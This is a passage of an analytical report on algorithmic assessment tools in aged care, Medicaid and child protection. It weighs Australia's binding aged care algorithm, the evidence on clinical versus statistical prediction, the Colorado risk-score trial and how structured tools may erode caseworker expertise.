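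The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the trial data were good enough for this purpose. Some tests had little data. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of the incontinence scales, or fewer than about 660 people for each scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because the others didn't meet the criteria for those tests. Assessors also rarely used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department stressed their importance.

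Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that ran alongside funding assessments in 2024–25. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. Its review did not cover whether the algorithm would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker, so it can't be used as evidence that the algorithm would.

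In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override, officials later told a Senate hearing. Assessors may not have expected this. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, writes that early departmental guidance had promised them an override. In its talking points for 31 October 2025, the day before the change, the department answered the objection "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement" by saying that assessors use their clinical judgement to complete the tool.

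Senators have disputed where the ban on overrides comes from. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) objected that the ban appears in a user guide, and that rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which the department cites, does not mention overrides. Scarr, who sits on the committee that scrutinised the rules, said nobody had suggested to it that such guidelines would follow. The department argues that the rule prescribes the criteria for each level so tightly that nobody can lawfully approve a level other than the one the criteria give. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the result. A rule can therefore remove a professional's authority without mentioning it, so senators who checked the wording could easily miss the effect.

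### What the assessor still decides

In each case, an assessor gathers the information and an assessment delegate makes the formal decision. If the tool puts a man at level 3 for ongoing home support but both of them doubt the result, their options depend on why they doubt it.

| What they believe | What they can do |
|---|---|
| An answer is wrong | Correct it. After the decision, the delegate has 42 days to request a correction |
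| He needs short-term restorative, transition or end-of-life care | Override the result and recommend that care |
| He should move into residential care | Override the result, as long as they don't also recommend ongoing home support |
| Every answer is right, but he needs level 4 | Accept level 3. He can ask for a review within 28 days of receiving the decision |

The software still has an override function, which prompts assessors for a reason, but the department monitors how they use it and raises improper overrides with their employers.

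*What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that Senator David Pocock asked at the Senate hearing in March 2026 what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, said the delegate checks that assessors have filled in the tool as they were trained to. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," Atkinson said, and to confirm that the information accurately represents the person.

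Assessors can also write notes in free-text fields. In the trials, they told the department they valued these fields. The algorithm doesn't use the notes, but assessors later use them to write a support plan, which recommends services and helps the older person understand what is available. Writing the plan is professional work, but it doesn't affect the person's funding level or priority.

Officials also said assessors did about 24% of assessments by phone. An assessor on the phone can't watch someone struggle out of a chair or notice there is no food in the kitchen. This matters more when the result is binding, because nobody can adjust the level later to make up for a missed observation. The 24% figure doesn't show that people assessed by phone get less funding, but the department could check by comparing their results with those of similar people who had a home visit.

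The ban on overrides has no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. The department's guidance instead encourages assessors to use culturally appropriate instruments, so that assessments are "trauma aware and healing informed". As with the VI-SPDAT, a better interview may produce more accurate answers, but it doesn't change how the algorithm weighs them.

### The case for a binding result

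The government's main argument is fairness. Greg Pugh, another department official, told the Senate that people with similar clinical needs used to get vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level 4, the highest level in the old programme, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Pugh also said that some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds that had built up under the old programme.

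Limited funding strengthens this argument. An assessor who has spent three hours in someone's home knows that person's needs well but hasn't met the people competing for the same money. If the assessor moves one client up a level, somebody else may have to wait longer or receive less. Sympathetic assessors would probably move clients up more often than strict ones, which would bring back the differences between assessors that the tool is supposed to remove. A binding result also gives an assessor a simple answer when a family demands more money.

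Pugh's figures are weaker evidence than they look. Some jurisdictions may have more people with severe needs, so a fair system could approve different shares at level 4. People may also leave money unspent because they can't find a care worker or are saving it for an emergency. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, has said the $4 billion was incorrectly allocated. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* accepts that this may be true, but argues that fixing allocation errors doesn't give people a system they can understand and contest.

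Treating people with the same answers identically is also fair only if the answers capture what matters. Two people with the same coded answers get the same level, even if the free text describes an important difference between them.

### Low levels and low priorities

Critics mostly argue that the tool gives people too little. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) claims that the algorithm consistently underestimates both need and priority. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Those examples deserve investigation, but they can't show how common errors are because they aren't a random sample. Providers also have a financial interest in higher funding levels.

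Motor neurone disease is a more convincing example. People with this disease lose the ability to move, speak and eventually breathe, often quickly, so someone who manages fairly well on the day of the assessment may need far more help within months. The charity MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) reported hundreds of complaints and concerns about the tool from assessors, families and advocacy organisations. On 3 June 2026, the government announced a priority assessment pathway for people with the disease. According to Liao, it did so after the IAT had repeatedly failed to identify the urgency of rapidly worsening cases. The pathway suggests that the problem went beyond a few careless assessors, but it covers only one diagnosis, and other conditions can also worsen quickly.

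Critics also question the science. An article in the trade publication Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them, although errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out. Its stronger point is that no studies have examined how well integrated assessments predict the services people use and what happens to them. Even if researchers have shown that a depression scale detects depression, they still have to test whether the formula that turns the results into a funding level reflects how much home care a depressed person needs.

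The department has blamed wrong results on the information assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that the department had "missed the point". The department is right when an assessor misread or skipped a question, but if every answer is accurate and the level is still too low, the assessor has no wrong answer to correct.

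An assessor in that position could still exaggerate the answers, as caseworkers did in Wisconsin. The department monitors overrides, but exaggerated answers wouldn't be recorded as overrides. The department could check for exaggeration by comparing answers from before and after 1 November 2025. If assessors began recording worse mobility or memory as soon as they lost the override, and the people they assessed were otherwise similar, they were probably working around the rule.

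### Requests for review

An older person who disagrees with a decision can ask the department to reconsider it. By late March 2026, the department had registered about 800 requests under the new law. It had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. Liao reports much higher figures for early June:

| Requests for review since November 2025 | Number by early June 2026 |
|---|---|
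| Received | 989 |
| Finalised | 606 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

The last four rows add up to 541, which leaves 65 finalised requests without a stated outcome. The department changed or set aside the decision in 22% of all finalised cases, or 59% if we count only the cases where it either upheld or changed the decision. Supporters of the tool can correctly cite the lower percentage, and critics the higher one.

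Neither figure measures the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good reason, and some requests may concern decisions that didn't depend on the algorithm. Reviewers are presumably bound by the same criteria as delegates. If so, they can correct a wrong answer but can't raise a level just because it seems too low for the person. A decision they uphold may therefore be legally correct and still leave someone without enough help.

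The department received 170 requests in 2024–25. Since November 2025, the monthly rate has been about ten times higher. Many more people are contesting decisions, but the decisions haven't necessarily become ten times worse. Assessors can no longer settle disagreements themselves, and people have learned from months of press coverage that they can complain.

Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, fewer than 1 in 100 people assessed between November and early June asked for a review. But many people who need home care are ill or confused, and some have nobody to help them write to the department within 28 days, so the low rate doesn't show that the rest were satisfied.

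### The Senate's bill and the Ombudsman's report

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential. MND Australia worried that the Ombudsman would look only at complaints and not at the algorithm.

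By June, the government was reviewing how the system set priorities, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported that this "rapid review" wouldn't consider human oversight. On 2 July, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The Greens, the conservative Coalition and Senator Pocock sponsored it, and the governing Labor Party voted against it. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae promised the government would create its own mechanism for contested results.

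The bill would let qualified assessors change a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they thought the algorithm had got their case wrong. This would help people whose level is too low. But if assessors can only move people up, either average funding will rise or, if the budget doesn't grow, waiting times will get longer. The sponsors' case would be stronger if they explained how to pay for the changes.

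The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and the law had not changed when the Ombudsman reported on 26 October. The government has meanwhile added an escalation pathway for complex cases. Liao explains that assessors can use it to change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding.

The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information didn't adequately explain how answers produced results. The department also hadn't complied with two recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier government scheme that used automated income calculations to demand welfare debts many people didn't owe. The first was that people affected by automated decisions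 should get a plain-language explanation and a route to review, and that agencies should publish their algorithms and the rules behind them. The second was that a dedicated body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, someone at the department had written in an email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions make sense because the department's staff could inspect the equations but the public couldn't. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

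The department defended its testing by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and the more than 200,000 from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or estimate how many people had received a wrong one. The investigation's findings are good evidence that the department ran the system badly, but they don't show whether the tool gives people too little care.

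The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. This power wouldn't be limited to results that are too low, unlike the one in the Senate's bill as Aged Care Insite describes it. The department noted the recommendation without accepting it and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority, due to be published in the first half of 2027.

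The government has also planned to use a standard assessment to calculate budgets for people in the National Disability Insurance Scheme. Healthed treats the aged care and disability systems as part of the same problem.

### Arkansas

The American state of Arkansas made a similar change in 2016. Nurses there had used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled and older people received through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The state then began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their assessment answers and gave each group a set number of hours.

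Colin Lecher described the results in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (The Verge, 2018). Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. An assessor recorded that another person had no foot problems because that person was an amputee. Lawyers challenging the system discovered that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, which had produced wrong results for hundreds of people. The contractor had also used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems.

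In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against using the algorithm to set the plaintiffs' hours. The plaintiffs argued that the state hadn't given the public proper notice of the change, and a county judge struck down the rule on that ground in 2018. Like the Australian Ombudsman, the courts considered how the government had introduced and run the system, not how many hours of care people needed. But the lawsuit forced the state to explain its calculations, which exposed errors that a nurse who saw only the final number of hours would have struggled to find. This is a good reason to publish enough of the Australian algorithm for outsiders to reproduce its results.

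### Compliance without a choice

Australian assessors have to accept a level 3 whether they think it is right or dangerously low, so their compliance isn't evidence of automation bias. The complaints suggest that at least some of them don't trust the algorithm.

Compliance doesn't show that assessors have lost skill either. They still conduct interviews, choose instruments and write support plans. Officials in Canberra now control a decision that assessors used to make, which is deskilling in Braverman's sense, but the change on 1 November did not itself make assessors less able to make it. Whether their judgement would fade after years of not making that decision is a separate question. Parliament could restore their authority by passing a law, but assessors would have to relearn any skill they had lost.

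## How good is the judgement that the tool replaces?

If assessors lose skill by relying on a tool, the size of the loss depends on how good they were to begin with. Psychologists have compared professionals' predictions with statistical ones since the 1950s, and on average the statistical ones have been more accurate. But assessors do more than predict, and a randomised trial in Colorado suggests that child protection workers can add something to a good statistical model.

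### Formulas against professionals

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe two ways to turn the facts about someone into a prediction. In the clinical method, a person thinks the facts over, sometimes with colleagues, while in the mechanical method a formula combines them. Both can start from the same interview, so comparing them tests how well people combine information, not how well they collect it.

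In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between professionals' predictions and those of statistical formulas. Most of the professionals were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes included academic success, reoffending and violence. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion from nearly 100 studies in a 1989 article in *Science*. They argued that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts and weights each fact by how well it has predicted outcomes before, neither of which people do reliably.

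Mechanical prediction has a modest average advantage over clinical judgement. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Inconsistency explains part of the gap. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians read the personality test profiles of 861 patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test, then built a formula for each clinician that applied those weights every time. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Australian officials defended their binding aged care tool by pointing to differences between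 assessors. Goldberg's result suggests that a single assessor may also treat similar cases differently.

There is less direct evidence about social workers. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (2026) compared 581 child and family social workers with ChatGPT on predictions about 12 real referrals. ChatGPT was more accurate than the average social worker on 11 of them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Twelve referrals are too few to say much about child protection in general, but the social workers showed no sign of being unusually good at forecasting from a written file.

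None of this shows that a particular form predicts better than the person filling it in, so an agency can't defend a tool as weak as the VI-SPDAT by citing Meehl. The Los Angeles researchers found that it predicted adverse events barely better than chance. They didn't ask caseworkers to make the same predictions, so we don't know whether caseworkers would have done better.

### Overrides in probation and bail

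Professionals might still improve on a formula if they left most scores alone and changed one only when they knew something important. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg. A sensible person who knew about the leg would override the formula's prediction that he will go this week.

In probation, overrides have tended to make predictions worse. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten found in 2016 that nearly all overrides by American federal probation officers raised the risk level, mostly for people convicted of sex offences. These people reoffended at rates closer to the original level than to the new one. Guay and Parent found in 2018 that overrides also reduced the accuracy of a risk tool used in Quebec.

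An officer may raise a sex offender's risk level because another offence would be terrible, even if the officer doesn't think one is likely. That can justify closer supervision, but not a change to the prediction. Agencies could keep the two separate by letting officers leave the original risk level in place and record the extra supervision as its own decision. Supervision also makes the predictions harder to test, since it may prevent some offences and uncover others.

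In a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. An agency that banned overrides would therefore prevent many bad decisions but lose some very good ones. It would do better to find out whose overrides help, but that requires reliable data on outcomes, which many agencies don't have.

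### When experience produces skill

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein studied experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains regular cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and they get enough practice and good feedback to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

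Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions for some of their judgements, because there are real signs to detect and the nurses have seen enough sick babies to learn them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could spot a dangerous infection in a baby before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. When researchers took them through specific incidents, they identified cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A later programme taught these cues to new nurses.

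Feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true.

People can feel confident in their judgement without having learned the right lessons from experience. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. An experienced social worker's certainty about a family, even if sincere, is therefore weak evidence on its own that the judgement is right.

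Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". So we have to look separately at each judgement social workers make and ask what feedback they get on it, rather than ask whether they have good judgement in general.

### Feedback in child protection, housing and care

A child protection team gets poor feedback on its decisions about which reports to investigate. The worst outcomes are rare and may take years to appear. If the team closes a case and hears nothing more, the child may be safe, or may be suffering without anyone reporting it. If the team investigates and the child does well, the child may never have been in danger, or the investigation may have helped. An investigator who looks hard enough may also find some problem in a safe home, which would make the team's suspicion look justified.

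The investigator who visits the home gets better feedback on some questions. If a neighbour reports that there is no food in the house, the investigator can look in the kitchen. An investigator who visits hundreds of homes could plausibly become very good at telling whether a child is in danger today but remain poor at predicting whether that child will enter foster care within two years.

Housing triage has similar problems. A caseworker may never learn what happened to someone who didn't get a home. If someone who did get one stays out of hospital, the caseworker can't tell how much the housing helped. But caseworkers can quickly learn whether a client trusts them, because clients who don't often stop turning up.

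Care assessment probably gives professionals the best chance to learn. A nurse can watch a man try to get out of a chair and see whether he needs help. Predicting how much help he'll need in six months is harder, but a nurse who keeps visiting will find out. An assessor who visits once and hands the case to a care provider won't find out, so experience alone may not improve the assessor's recommendations. An agency could fix this fairly cheaply by telling assessors what happened to the people they assessed.

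Statistical models work well for outcomes that are rare or appear late, because they can learn from far more cases than any person will see. They work less well when the decision changes the outcome. If an investigation protects a child, a model trained on the records may wrongly predict that similar children don't need investigating, and an experienced worker can make the same mistake.

### Predicting risk and choosing help

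In the standard comparison, the clinician and the formula start with the same facts. In practice, an assessor has to obtain those facts, perhaps by persuading a frightened woman to explain a bruise or by noticing that her son answers every question for her. A formula can't do well if she says nothing. Assessors also have to choose help that the person will accept. Accuracy studies don't test these abilities, so they don't show whether assessors have them.

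Even a perfect prediction of risk wouldn't settle who should get help. Suppose a team can investigate only one of two children. The first has a 30% chance of serious harm, but a caseworker already visits every week, and an investigation would lower the chance only to 29%. The second has a 10% chance of serious harm because a violent man has just moved in, and an investigation would lower it to 4%. The first child is in more danger, but an investigation would reduce the second child's risk by six times as much.

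A tool may also predict a different outcome from the one the worker cares about. Many child protection models predict whether a child will enter foster care. This partly predicts the agency's own actions, since agencies recommend placements. Developers choose placement because agencies record it reliably and it usually signals serious concern. Allegheny's call screeners objected that placement isn't what they are trying to find out.

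### The Colorado trial

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether child protection workers make better decisions when they can see a risk score. The trial took place in a large, mostly white and fairly prosperous Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers discussed new reports and decided which families to investigate, choosing about 30%.

The score worked like Allegheny's. A child's chance of entering foster care within two years was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for the highest score, 20. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and didn't use the current allegation.

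Someone on the team looked up the report's reference number, and the software calculated the score from existing records, so workers didn't have to fill in a questionnaire. They could already look up nearly all the information the software used. They didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills randomised households, so a child whose family was reported again stayed in the same group. The team saw a score on the screen for roughly half the families and held its usual discussion without one for the rest.

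The randomisation had some faults. The organisation running the software accidentally overwrote the group assignments of some families, so Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children. An attempt to fix this then moved 80 children from the control group to the group with scores, and made large sibling groups with no recorded mother more likely to get scores. Grimon and Mills adjusted for family size in those cases and found no sign that the two groups differed at the start.

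The researchers measured harm by linking the children to statewide hospital records. Their index combines six measures, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and visits related to drugs or alcohol. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
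|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (the reference point) | Down 0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | Down 21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per child | 0.543 | Down 13% | 0.112 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per child | 0.012 | Down 16% | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the harm index | 1.5% | Down 60% | 0.004 |

The fall in injuries would be important if real, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The large drop in the most extreme cases is statistically more convincing, but Grimon and Mills hadn't registered that comparison in advance. They also found no clear change in how many children were reported again or entered foster care.

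The result for the harm index is fragile too. Grimon and Mills had registered the hospital measures in advance, but not how they would combine them. In the January 2025 version, the index had five measures, and the result for all 4,681 children narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 2026 version added visits related to drugs or alcohol, and the result narrowly passed. The estimated effect hardly changed, so the addition doesn't cast doubt on its direction, but which side of the threshold the result fell on deserves little weight.

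### Disparities in the trial

Without the score, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families suffered more harm than other children. Black children also appeared to suffer more, but the estimate was imprecise because they made up less than 4% of the sample. With the score, the gaps for all four groups appeared to shrink by half or more, but none of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. The 2025 version had reported that the four reductions were jointly highly significant, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a software error and withdrew it.

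Among children with below-average scores, teams without the score investigated Black children far more often than other children. Teams with the score investigated the two groups at similar rates. This is encouraging, but some of the subgroups compared had only a couple of dozen Black children. Grimon and Mills found no clear increase in harm among the Black children with low scores, but with so few children they could easily have missed one.

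Overall, the trial found no evidence that the score made disparities worse and weak evidence that it reduced them. A trial in a county with a larger Black population would be a much better test.

### How the workers used the score

Teams seem to have chosen better when they had the score, even though they investigated about the same share of children overall and about the same share of those with high scores. Investigators who visited the chosen families found injuries on about 11% of the children when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also went on to suffer slightly less harm when the score was available, but that difference was significant only at the 10% level.

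Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The meeting notes offer some support. With the score available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in the notes.

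Word counts can't show how people reasoned, and a worker might write "prior" just because they saw a high score. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any number reminded teams to think about the family's history. But if the improvement in children's health is real, the workers must have been using something besides the score to decide whom to investigate, since following the score mechanically would have increased investigations of high scorers.

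The algorithm never made the decisions alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams with the score did slightly better under realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, with no sign of a matching reduction in harm.

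The trial also shows a weakness in unaided judgement. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when it could. The workers had access to most of the same history in both cases, but they apparently used it better when it was summarised in a score.

A second trial found that staff responded more directly to a score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised whether supervisors saw a score for each of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Foster placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Reports may have fallen because children were safer at home or because more of them were in foster care. Baron and colleagues found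 no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

### Whether the score displaced judgement

The Colorado trial is good evidence that a score doesn't inevitably displace professional judgement. The teams could see a score and managers encouraged them to consult it, but they still made decisions that the score alone can't explain. Eiermann and colleagues report that workers in Douglas County, Colorado, also mostly trusted their own reading of a case.

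But the county had set up the tool in a way that protected workers' judgement. Workers knew that the score left out the current allegation, so they had a clear reason to consider the allegation themselves. They discussed each case as a group and had to reach a unanimous decision. An Australian aged care assessor, by contrast, enters nearly everything the algorithm uses and then has to accept the result.

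The Colorado workers also didn't have to fill in a questionnaire. They got a summary of a family's history with almost no effort, which may have left them more time to think. A caseworker who has to ask a homeless woman a fixed list of questions has less time for conversation with her, and may damage her trust. The trial doesn't show whether the benefits would remain if workers had to use a questionnaire, so agencies can't assume from it that they would.

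Grimon and Mills randomised families, and the same workers handled both groups, so we can't tell from their study whether the workers lost skill. If using the score had gradually made them worse at judging a family without it, their decisions about the control group would have been worse, making the score look more helpful. Detecting this loss of skill would require a comparison with workers who had never used the score.

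## How assessors might lose skill or never acquire it

Although their Colorado trial didn't test for it, Grimon and Mills note that algorithms may affect workers' competence over time, as well as which workers an agency can recruit and keep. They think the long-run effects in child protection could be good, because people sometimes learn to make better decisions by working with AI. The opposite worry involves six steps:

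1. The assessor's attention narrows to the fields the form requires.
2. The assessor stops weighing the facts into a view of the case, because the tool supplies one.
3. The assessor never hears whether the score was right.
4. Supervisors check that forms are complete instead of discussing the reasoning behind them.
5. Experienced staff leave.
6. Newcomers learn the tool in place of the craft.

An assessor who no longer weighs facts might slowly lose the ability to do so, which is called deskilling. An office can also become less skilled without any individual getting worse, if skilled assessors leave and their replacements never learn to weigh facts. Researchers have found evidence for parts of this sequence, but in different places and often while studying something else.

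### Filling in the form and forming a view

As part of a trial in six English local authorities, reported in *Evaluation of the Safeguarding Children Assessment and Analysis Framework (SAAF)* (Macdonald, Lewis and colleagues, 2017), two researchers with long experience of child protection read 174 social work assessments of complex cases. Most listed who lived in the child's household, largely because the form had a section for it. Fewer than one in ten summarised the family's relationships, and almost none included a social history.

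The social workers seem to have focused on what was on the form. But most of the authorities' forms also had headings for the areas of a child's development, and only a third of the assessments covered all the relevant areas in enough detail. *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision-Making*, a systematic review, similarly reports that staff only partly completed some sections of tools for assessing neglect, such as the one on environmental factors. The review found only three studies of how tools influence decisions about neglect, too few for firm conclusions.

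The English assessments were even weaker in their analysis of the facts. Only 20 of the 174 clearly explained what had caused the family's situation or what was sustaining it, and only three considered an alternative explanation. A mother who keeps missing appointments, for example, might be hiding something or might be afraid that officials will take her child. Macdonald and colleagues found the same weakness in teams trained to use a structured tool and in teams that carried on as usual, so we can't attribute it to the tool.

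Some assessors clearly keep weighing the facts. Wisconsin caseworkers who raised a child's scores ahead of a December crisis had already formed a view of what the child needed. Colorado's teams seem to have thought more about a family's circumstances when they could see a score, though they didn't have to fill in a form to get the score.

### Feedback and supervision

Child protection workers got poor feedback on their decisions long before they had scores. A score could make it harder to learn from the feedback they do get. Suppose a caseworker would have judged a child fairly safe, but sees a score of 18 before forming a view and sends an investigator, who finds injuries. The caseworker learns that the score was useful, but not that their own judgement would have been wrong. This is the most speculative of the six steps. An agency could avoid the problem by having staff write down their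 own view before they see the score. The teams in Douglas County were supposed to reach a view before opening it.

Fear of blame also hinders learning. Munro (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection*, argues that too many agencies punish mistakes, so workers hide them and colleagues can't learn from them. Munro also warns that people who fear blame may let a risk tool make the hard decision to avoid responsibility for it. Those workers have less reason to review their own thinking if the case goes badly.

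According to Munro, workers come to believe that they will be blamed more for breaking a procedure than for doing poor work with a family. In England, some avoided using their judgement by treating guidance as fixed rules. Supervisors respond to the same fear, and in such an agency they have good reason to check first whether the form is complete.

In almost half of the English assessments, the researchers thought there were gaps that neither the social worker nor the manager who signed the assessment had recognised. We don't know whether managers would have spotted more gaps before standard forms existed. Managers may also have too little time to look for gaps. At the Wisconsin agency, each supervisor oversees six to eight case managers and about 140 cases. But the same agency uses its 7ei meetings to train new caseworkers, so introducing a tool can also lead to better supervision.

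### Who leaves and what newcomers learn

Saxena and Guha cite research suggesting that caseworkers need about two years to learn the job. Most leave within two years, so agencies lose many of them just as they are becoming competent. They also cite Callahan and Swift, who argue that risk assessments have made turnover worse by putting caseworkers in conflict with families and frustrating the caseworkers until they quit. If that's right, an agency could lose much of its expertise because of a tool, even if no caseworker's judgement got worse from using it. But the turnover may have come before the tools. To find out, a researcher could compare resignation rates at agencies that adopted the same tool in different years.

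When experienced people leave, an agency loses skill only if their experience had taught them something. In a doctoral thesis, Kleipoedszus (2024) found that novices, competent practitioners and experts differed in how they evaluated risk and which interventions they chose. The experts' choices weren't necessarily better, particularly in a field where people get so little feedback.

Newcomers do learn the tool. In Wisconsin, experienced colleagues taught them how to raise a foster parent's pay without attracting attention. Saxena and Guha also argue that risk assessments lead inexperienced caseworkers to believe they are being objective, even when some of the answers record their own impressions of a family. A caseworker who believes this has little reason to question those impressions, and learning to question them is a large part of learning to assess. The concern is reasonable, but the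 two case managers they interviewed had two and eight years' experience, so the interviews are weak evidence of how beginners think.

### Structured Decision Making in Queensland

The most direct research on tools and expertise comes from Queensland, Australia, which introduced Structured Decision Making (SDM) after a public inquiry. SDM is a family of assessment tools for particular points in a child protection case, developed by the Children's Research Center in Wisconsin. The blog post *why are changes made in child protection* (2014) quotes a 2004 report in which Forster called for tools to "help regulate, standardize and record" the decisions of frontline staff.

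Gillingham and Humphreys (2010), in *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision Making Tools*, studied how staff at Queensland's Department of Child Safety used four SDM tools at intake and during investigations. Gillingham did the ethnographic fieldwork in 2007 for a PhD, observing practice and interviewing workers. They concluded that staff weren't using the tools as the designers had intended, and that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise.

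One SDM tool, the Family Risk Evaluation Tool, was meant to help staff identify the children most in need of a service. Gillingham (2009) found that practitioners didn't use it to make decisions and saw it as "just another form to fill in". According to the blog post, Gillingham reported in a later paper that workers went back and fitted the data to decisions they had already made, and that the tools had no discernible effect on consistency, which was one of the main reasons for introducing them.

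These findings make the conclusion about expertise puzzling. If workers decided first and filled in the form afterwards, they were still practising their judgement, so the tools can't have weakened it by taking over the decision. The tools could still have done harm by taking time or giving managers an excuse not to develop staff in other ways.

Gillingham's account suggests that managers play a part. In *Social work and child protection*, Gillingham recalls that qualified social workers were "few and far between" in the department, which relied on in-house training and decision tools to make up for it. Gillingham's *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011) also draws attention to how an organisation regards its tools in relation to its practitioners' expertise. It claims only that using the tools "may impair professional development".

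Gillingham seems to use "expertise" to mean much more than predicting harm. According to Gillingham's account of the fieldwork, workers with degrees in other subjects often lacked the knowledge, skill and inclination to engage with parents and deal with the problems that had led to a report. Some unqualified workers did excellent work, but they felt ill-equipped and took every opportunity to learn more. Research participants thought higher education would improve decisions more than the SDM tools did.

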